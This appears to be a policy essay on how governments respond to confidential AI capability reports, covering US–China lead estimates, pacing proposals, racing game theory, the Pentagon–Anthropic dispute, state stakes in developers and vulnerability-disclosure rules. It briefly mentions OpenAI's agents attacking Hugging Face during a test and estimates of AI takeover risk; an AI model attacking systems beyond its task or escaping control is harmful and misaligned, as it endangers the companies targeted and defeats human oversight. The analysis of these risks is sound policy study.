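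The Kennedy administration learned from secret sources that it had a large lead, but it kept building missiles. It eventually stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, well below what some Air Force commanders wanted, so knowing about the lead may have limited the build-up without reversing it.

The Kennedy administration also made its nuclear lead public. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said in a speech that even after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. Khrushchev had been threatening to force the Western powers out of Berlin, and the administration wanted him to know that his bluff no longer worked.

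Seven months later, in May 1962, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many historians think Gilpatric's speech helped prompt this. The missiles would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that they would have evened up the balance of power. But he put more weight on protecting Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey, and in early 1962 he heard that his newest long-range missile compared badly with the Minuteman.

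Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but he learned from the speech, as did everyone else, that the Americans knew too. He could no longer rely on bluffing and needed real missiles within range of the United States, which he could deploy quickly and cheaply in Cuba. The speech therefore plausibly contributed to his decision, but he might well have acted on the imbalance alone once he understood that he couldn't correct it with missiles based in the Soviet Union. The case is stronger evidence that announcing a lead is dangerous than that knowing about one is.

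### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI tests unreleased models in confidence and publishes estimates of how far China is behind, and its mandate covers both. NIST, its parent agency, says CAISI must assess the state of international AI competition, and describes this work as part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model answers correctly with probability

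σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI found the abilities that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and then compared the trend lines for each country's best public models.

DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. On tests that DeepSeek chose itself, its model matched American models released only two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public, so developers could not easily have trained for them. That makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's, but the choice of tests can still change the estimated gap by six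 months.

The lead also varies by task, which a single figure can't show. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but on a set of hard hacking problems DeepSeek's model scored 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71. CAISI had to infer the 32 from a partial sample. The estimate covers only released models, so if American developers hold a model back for a month of government testing, the measured lead shrinks by a month although nobody's capability has changed. Officials who read confidential reports know about unreleased American models and may therefore believe the lead is longer, but they have no such reports from Chinese developers.

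On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report features in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, said that China had caught up at the frontier.

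A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a different picture, though only of cyber capabilities. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.) In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 browser-hacking tasks, while the strongest American models succeeded in about 20. The testers called the results preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an earlier British estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

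By mid-September Kimi K3 had slipped from third to ninth in one general ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that China's lag might grow to nine months because of tighter chip controls and new barriers to distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Within seven months, a minister could have read that the US lead was eight months, that it had vanished, and that it was growing again.

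### What officials made of the lead

President Trump used America's lead as an argument against slowing down. LBC's *Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns of 'exponential' threat of AI* reproduces a September post in which he wrote, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," and added that whoever won AI would win. When he created the Super Intelligence Force in October, he said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

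Clayton, who leads the force, drew the same conclusion from the competition. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he called winning the race "a national security prerogative" and said of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that "we need to stay ahead of them". Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* quotes him saying in the same interview that the country had to "lead and lead responsibly", and reports that he described new work on risk and accountability. He evidently sees no conflict between the two aims, and there is none as long as safety work causes no delay.

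None of these statements cites a confidential report. The administration promised to win the race in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, before CAISI had published any of these estimates, so they can't have created that ambition and at most failed to reduce it.

For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. In practice, she found, the answer was "the larger, the better". Officials who see China behind on benchmarks worry instead about its electricity, engineers, data or some secret advantage. Qian argues that most of these do little for frontier models in the short run. Cheap power, for example, cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. If she is right, better measurements alone will not produce restraint, because no measured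 lead would be enough.

### Amodei's case for spending the lead

The most prominent argument for using the lead to slow down came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he was persuaded because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

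He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside the companies, that companies in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. But in a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects with no such limits will pull ahead. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and distillation, to make the lead as large as possible and give the companies "breathing room".

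CAISI estimates that China is eight months behind. If China keeps its speed and American companies take an extra 12 months to reach some dangerous capability, China will get there four months before them. The year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the American lead, so staying ahead would require either a wider lead or slower progress in China.

China might slow down anyway if its developers depend on learning from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from those models through distillation. If so, slowing American development would also slow China's, and the American lead would provide more time than the current gap suggests. But several Chinese companies deny relying on distillation, and nobody knows how fast they would progress without it. The committee used its finding to call for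 an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, which is a reason to build more rather than slow down.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei. Elon Musk did too, but he said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would be a much weaker restraint than slowing research, because it would protect the public from misuse but let the frontier advance where foreign governments could not see it.

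Critics pointed out that Amodei has an interest in the outcome. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that companies worried about their unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. In NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), Jack Clark replied that one company acting alone would not relieve the pressure on the rest. Any government that Clark would like to see slow down could likewise argue that acting alone would not relieve the pressure on other governments.

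Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what America would be leading in, how long the lead must last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He also asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development and uphold American hegemony. Amodei's essay supports both this reading of the proposal as a plan to lock in a lead and the view of American readers, who saw a plan to slow down.

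Others thought Amodei had not gone far enough. After he published a sequel in November, the blogger thezvi objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example, and that this pushed others to race. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026, argues that developers should probably slow down now. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if they build as fast as they can. He speaks only for himself, but his example suggests that knowing closely what models can do doesn't necessarily make someone want to go faster.

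### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions usually used to justify a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If so, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader's project before it succeeds. An AI able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to keep control. Even if they kept control, a few people would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

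The risk of attack also complicates the argument that a leading government will show restraint. A lead large enough to leave time for safety is large enough to frighten the rival into attacking. A rival that still thinks it can win has less reason to attack, but then the race is close and neither government has time to be careful.

Katzke and Futerman compare the choice to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would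 hold back. A government that has just learned it is well ahead may well value racing alone at closer to 9.

Another of their examples suggests how a report could encourage restraint. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If a report on the American lead convinced officials that China was so far behind that its chance was only 5 per cent, the same reasoning would lead them to wait.

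In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related case about AGI, meaning AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. They doubt that a narrow lead would let anyone dominate, since rivals can steal models, copy them or sabotage the leader. They also argue that much safety research is useful only to those who can stop. A test that reveals a dangerous model does little good if competition forces the developer, or a government that receives the result, to carry on.

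From these two points, they derive payoffs in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing never does worse than holding back, and it does better if there is any chance that the rival races. This holds for any payoffs in the same order, and the order is all they ask readers to take seriously.

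So Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case depends on their further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival would hold back with a probability of 80 per cent if the home state did. Holding back is then worth 2.4, and racing is worth less only if it would push the rival's probability of holding back below 70 per cent. That could easily happen between two suspicious governments. But if the rival has already decided what to do, restraint achieves nothing, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its opponent will race.

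Katzke and Futerman reply that such certainty is unrealistic. In 2025 they could also say that no AGI race was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier models. That claim is harder to defend for Washington after the statements of autumn 2026, though it may still be true of Beijing. Their argument is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. They accept that a state can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and an official who only wants to stay eight months ahead could claim to be doing that.

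The threat of sabotage is uncertain too. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two co-authors argued in March 2025 that rivals would disable any project that neared superintelligence. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that experts at RAND, a research organisation, answered that rivals had struggled to learn how far along even nuclear programmes were and would find it harder with software. A rival that cannot tell who is ahead may not attack, but the leader also cannot reassure it by slowing down.

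### When a lead favours restraint

The three historical cases all come from one country and one family of weapons, within less than 20 years. Private companies didn't do the reporting in any of them, and the leader never slowed down to make the technology safer. The cases can suggest conditions that affect whether a leading state shows restraint, but they can't establish how often leading states do so.

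A leading government seems most likely to hold back when it has no immediate use for its advantage, but the United States did have one in 1944. It also needs good information about both its rival and itself, which Truman lacked in 1949 and Kennedy had by late 1961. It helps if the government expects its advantage to fade, because an agreement now then looks better than one later. Bush and Conant reasoned this way, but they lost the argument to people who expected the atomic monopoly to last.

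Leading states also accept limits more readily when the limits preserve their lead. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, recommended that the Senate approve the treaty banning above-ground nuclear tests, partly because it would prolong American technological superiority. The Soviet Union still signed because it had its own reasons to want the treaty. Amodei's plan depends on China similarly accepting limits that preserve an American lead. Meanwhile, many American officials treat any lead as too small and have not said how large it would have to be for them to stop.

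## Do reports lead governments to fund, direct or take over AI developers?

A government that wants a longer lead usually has to rely on companies it does not own. It can subsidise them, buy from them, take shares in them, give them orders or take them over. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with subsidies, equity stakes and dependence on state contracts rather than a seizure, so by his definition it is already under way. A confidential capability report could push a government towards any of these steps, but so could money, party politics or a contract dispute.

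### From subsidies to ownership

Officials mostly turn to subsidies when home developers lack something, such as computing power, and a report that a model falls short can strengthen the case for them. India's government pays for computing power for domestic developers, and Kalash cites reports that it may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. India wants its own models so that it doesn't depend on foreign ones, and would probably spend the money whatever Sarvam reported. Subsidies normally speed up a race, though governments can also fund safety research.

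Procurement depends more directly on knowing what a model can do. If an intelligence agency learns from a test that an unreleased model is good at breaking into networks, it has a reason to buy the model. The contract then gives the developer money and a motive to build whatever the agency wants next. It also gives the agency some influence over the developer, which a careful agency could use to insist on reliability.

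A state that owns shares in a developer gains when the developer's value rises, which usually gives it a reason to favour faster releases. But shares can also let the state restrain the developer. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for golden shares, which would let governments veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk.

Governments can also give AI developers orders without owning the companies. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report test results. The act also lets a president require companies to put government orders first, as AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) explains. The same law could therefore help officials learn of a capability and then obtain it. Orders can also slow a race. On 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested that the government should have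 authority to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Officials would most likely consider full ownership if they concluded that a model was a decisive weapon, or that a private company could not protect or control it. A state owner could pool several companies' staff and chips, which might speed up the national effort. Pooling would also end the race between those companies, removing one of their reasons to skip tests.

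### Sputnik and the secret warnings before it

In May 1955, more than two years before Sputnik, a secret paper for the US National Security Council warned that the first country to launch a satellite would gain great prestige, and that a Soviet success could unsettle America's allies. The government approved a satellite project but ranked it below military missiles. In 1957 intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite that year. President Eisenhower also had photographs of Soviet sites from U-2 spy planes. Five days after Sputnik's launch, he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

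The public and Congress were much more alarmed. In 1958 the United States set up a defence research agency, ARPA, and a civilian space agency, NASA. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put roughly a billion dollars into student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Congress also raised the National Science Foundation's budget from $40 million to $134 million.

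Eisenhower received another secret warning in November 1957, when the Gaither committee, a panel of outside advisers, told him that Soviet missiles would soon threaten American bombers on the ground. The committee recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years. Eisenhower rejected most of it, even after the main findings leaked to the Washington Post.

The government had known in secret much of what alarmed the public, and it had not started a crash programme. This suggests that a confidential report is less likely than a public shock to start a programme when it needs new money from Congress and the president is sceptical. But the British MAUD report of 1941, which told American officials in secret that an atomic bomb was feasible, helped to start the Manhattan Project without any public alarm. Roosevelt was receptive, and the war soon made it easy to spend large sums in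 secret.

A confidential report from a home developer is also closer to the MAUD report than to Sputnik. Officials learn from it what is possible, but they need intelligence on the rival, or a demonstration by the rival, to learn that they are behind.

### How Washington and Beijing reacted to DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment.

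Washington did not respond as it had in 1958. The federal government neither funded an American AI developer in response to DeepSeek nor took control of one. The largest investment plan of that month, the $500 billion Stargate data-centre venture, came from private companies. They announced it at the White House on 21 January, before the markets reacted to DeepSeek, and had been preparing it for much longer. Trump's order of 23 January to remove barriers to AI followed from a campaign promise. The clearest reactions to DeepSeek were defensive, with several agencies and states banning its app from official devices and members of Congress calling for tighter controls on chips.

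The Chinese government became more involved with DeepSeek around the release of its R1 model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 was released, so officials had noticed the company before the markets did. On 17 February, Liang and other business leaders met Xi Jinping. The government's attention also brought restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information about China's progress. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

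In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's after R1 came out. According to its sources, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, went back to Nvidia's for training, and released its next model late. If this is right, the government delayed DeepSeek by trying to make it less dependent on the United States, which suggests that state direction can slow a country down in the race even when officials mean to help.

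These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and outsiders do not know what DeepSeek told officials in confidence. Some Chinese state involvement had other causes. The government set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) three days before R1's release. In 2021, when officials mainly worried about online content, state bodies took a 1 per cent stake and a board seat in a subsidiary of ByteDance, which is now a leading AI developer.

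Still, this is the clearest case here of a government directing a developer because of what its model could do. A confidential report might well have had the same effect. Officials could discourage travel or recommend a chip supplier without public support or a large budget, as long as they believed the company mattered.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The American government came closest to compelling a developer in February 2026. The Pentagon had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, under special usage rules since March 2025, and in September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes this history from a court petition, in which Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

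Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon got worse after the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, because they disagreed about how the military had used Claude. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday evening to accept the Pentagon's terms. A defence official quoted in Copp and Duncan's *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* said that Hegseth would otherwise use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic serve the Pentagon "regardless of if they want to or not". Hegseth also threatened to cancel a $200 million contract and to declare the company a supply chain risk, which would bar military contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon.

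Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, and called the threats contradictory because one implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. The legal threat may also have been weak. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service.

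In March Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead. In August a federal judge in California struck it down under one law and found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one under a different law. That law covers risks from any supplier, hostile or not, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

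Knowledge of Claude's capabilities clearly played some part in the Pentagon's threat to commandeer it, since the Pentagon would hardly have wanted a model it thought useless. But officials had gained that knowledge by using Claude for almost a year, including on classified networks, and the ultimatum came more than three months before Executive Order 14409. The immediate cause was a contract term, as the appeals court majority also said. The majority denied that Anthropic's public views on safety had anything to do with the designation, but the California judge found that they did.

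Even the technical evidence concerned Claude's behaviour more than its capabilities. The D.C. Circuit majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The effect on the state-level race is mixed. The Pentagon gave up a model it had used for planning and cyber operations. But The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions* reports that the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google, xAI and OpenAI over uses that included drone swarms and cyberattacks, and that xAI agreed that same week to deploy its models on classified networks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation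 has cost it billions of dollars. Other developers therefore have a strong reason to accept military uses they dislike. They may also become less candid, since the NSA, which judges their models under the executive order, belongs to the department that blacklisted Anthropic.

### A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI

On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, adds that Altman wanted a government vehicle to hold the same share of every leading American developer. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Congress would probably have to approve any deal,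 according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*. Trump later said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, which also cites a source who said in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

Capability reports did not start these talks. Altman first raised the idea in 2025, well before the alarm over Mythos, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. His stated aim was to share AI's profits with the public. Trump wanted to make money, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). His administration bought almost 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. By late 2026 that holding was worth roughly $41 billion, according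 to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

Capability information probably mattered more to OpenAI's timing. Avcioglu reports growing pressure in Washington over security flaws linked to advanced models, and over cheap Chinese models that were nearly as good. Kalash suggests that a small government stake could help protect a company from harsher regulation.

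Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit a release. The sum, $42.6 billion, is only 0.6 per cent of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year. It would hardly outweigh a serious fear of disaster, but it might affect a closer decision, especially for a president who boasts about his investments. Kalash wants a separate public fund to hold any such shares, with little or no voting power. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the shares would give officials no new way to slow a developer down.

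Confidential reports could even discourage governments from buying stakes in AI developers. In November, Trump said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading charges, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A government that tests models before their release has the kind of inside knowledge that moves share prices. The legal risk will grow if OpenAI and Anthropic go public, as both have considered.

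### The argument over nationalisation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His prediction did not require the government to own the companies formally, and he thought they might work for it much as Lockheed Martin does. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that he expected shocking demonstrations, or serious attacks and accidents, to alarm the security agencies, after which proposals as drastic as outright nationalisation would reach the president.

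If Aschenbrenner is right, better reporting should bring a takeover closer. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded in April 2025 that the government did not know what the leading laboratories could do. One former researcher told them that officials were not allowed to talk to people at the laboratories, and that the laboratories tried to crack down on researchers they suspected of talking to the government. By late 2026 officials knew far more, and they had also seen OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. They responded with tests, a voluntary accord, temporary export controls and a demand for incident reports, but they did not start a state-run project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner's prediction still has up to two years to come true, but so far more information has led the government to supervise private companies more closely rather than replace them.

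The executives who discussed nationalisation in 2026 mostly gave reasons other than confidential reports. Futurism quotes Altman as saying, soon after the Pentagon's ultimatum, that it might be better if building AGI "were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely. It also quotes Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, as warning that Silicon Valley was inviting nationalisation if it took white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Karp was warning about political resentment, which a confidential test result would do little to change.

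In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues against any state control of AI developers, including minority stakes. He thinks that competing companies discover which ideas work, and that a government with a stake in some of them would end up choosing the firms and technical approaches. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. The Manhattan Project and the Moon landings suggest that governments can run large technical projects well when the goal is clear, but AI developers are still trying many approaches at once. If Thierer is right, a government that took over its developers to win the race would probably lose some of its lead.

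Supporters of public ownership care more about safety than about speed. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that society cannot leave to a few very rich men. A state owner would not need to release a model to please investors, and could make rival laboratories share their safety work. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this view because, in it, fewer teams mean a lower risk of disaster. In the earlier example with e = 1 and µ = 1, merging four American companies that face one Chinese competitor would cut the risk from 83 to 67 per cent, if the four had been as hostile to each other as to the Chinese company.

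But a public owner is safer only if it is more careful than the company it replaces. In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted to remove limits that the company wanted to keep. A state-run project might also pursue goals that no company has. Harris and Harris, for example, want a national project that would disrupt similar projects by America's adversaries from the start.

A rival would have good reason to fear such a project, and the D/e rule gives an idea of how much that fear could reduce safety. With a lead (D) of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If a takeover doubles the lead to 0.4 but also raises enmity to 1, meaning that the rival now regards an American win as no better than a disaster, the safety level stays at 0.4. If the takeover raises enmity to 1 without lengthening the lead, the safety level falls to 0.2.

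## Do governments use the reported capabilities themselves?

A government can gain a lot from a developer's model without owning the developer. If a company reports that an unreleased model finds unknown flaws in a widely used operating system, officials who protect hospitals from cyberattacks learn what to prepare for, and officials who break into foreign computers learn that a better tool exists and which company has it.

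Access gives officials more than a report does. Testers who work with the model for weeks learn how to get the best results from it, and they may leave with a list of real software flaws. Such a list loses its value quickly, because software makers repair the flaws they hear about. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cites an estimate of nine days from report to repair in 2018 and 2019. The 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 are long by comparison. An agency that found a flaw on the first day and kept quiet could exploit it for a month before any trusted partner had the model. The partners would then find many of the same flaws, so the agency would have a reason to use them before then.

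Software flaws are also the closest precedent, because governments have collected confidential reports of them for years.

### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules on security flaws, which took effect that September. A company that does business in China must tell the industry ministry about a flaw in its products within 48 hours of discovering it. At least some foreign companies comply. Independent researchers have no explicit duty to report, but they may not publish a flaw before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the product's maker and the ministry. Once they tell the maker, the maker has 48 hours to report the flaw to the ministry.

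The ministry soon enforced the rules. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on millions of servers, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry learned of the flaw from others about two weeks later and suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months.

The industry ministry is a civilian body, but the rules require it to pass the reports to the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT, the national centre for responding to cyberattacks. CNCERT shares its own database with outside organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that its membership list includes the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service; Topsec, a contractor for the Chinese military; and a research centre at a university with ties to military hacking. A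 report that a company files to protect its customers can therefore reach state hackers in three steps. Cary told The Record that it was as if American companies had to report flaws to CISA, and CISA then shared its database with the CIA and the NSA.

Cary and Del Rosso inferred this route from the rules and the membership lists. They could not trace an actual report through it because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can log in to the ministry's platform.

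China's Foreign Ministry told reporters that the rules aim to prevent leaks and that they support reporting flaws directly to makers, including foreign ones (Insurance Journal, 2025). Cary and Del Rosso accept that the system could help defenders, since security companies that saw the reports could learn to detect an attack before a fix existed. But a foreign company that filed reports told Cary and Del Rosso that it received none in return and was hearing about far fewer flaws from China than before.

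### Did Chinese hackers use the reported flaws?

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 said that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker), and called this a likely result of the new rules. Cary and Del Rosso treat this as support for their case, though they concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Later counts do not show a steady rise. Google's threat researchers attributed seven zero-days to Chinese state groups in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in 2024. These counts include only the cases that someone detected and could attribute, so they can neither confirm nor rule out an effect.

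Chinese groups had other sources of software flaws. They were already using zero-days on a large scale in early 2021, before the reporting rules, when they broke into Microsoft's Exchange email servers around the world. *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (Moriuchi and Ladd, 2017) found that the intelligence service had a hidden role in deciding what one national database published. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the service probably delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them first. By 2023, 151 companies belonged to a scheme that supplies this database, and its membership terms imply that they provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. According to Lawfare, employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, believed that security agencies also gave contractors exploits from a national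 hacking contest.

Showing that the 2021 rules caused more hacking would require tracing a flaw from a company's report to an attack that began before the repair, and nobody has publicly done so. The most suggestive evidence is a drop in published flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants. CNCERT's database published a few hundred of these each year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the ministry is not telling the makers about the flaws, but they also suggest that the database is waiting for repairs before publishing. The unpublished flaws could therefore be in use by hackers or just awaiting repair.

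There is much better evidence that governments can see the reported capabilities than that they use them. The rules give an intelligence service access to what companies report for safety purposes, and it would be surprising if the service never used it.

### How the United States decides which flaws to keep

American agencies also find or buy zero-days and keep some of them. They decide which ones through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. It works roughly as follows:

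1. An agency that has a new flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one business day. They have five more to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, specialists from both sides meet within seven business days and look for a compromise.
4. A board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. Its members include the CIA and the Pentagon, but also the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
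5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year.

The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations against how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much damage they could do with it.

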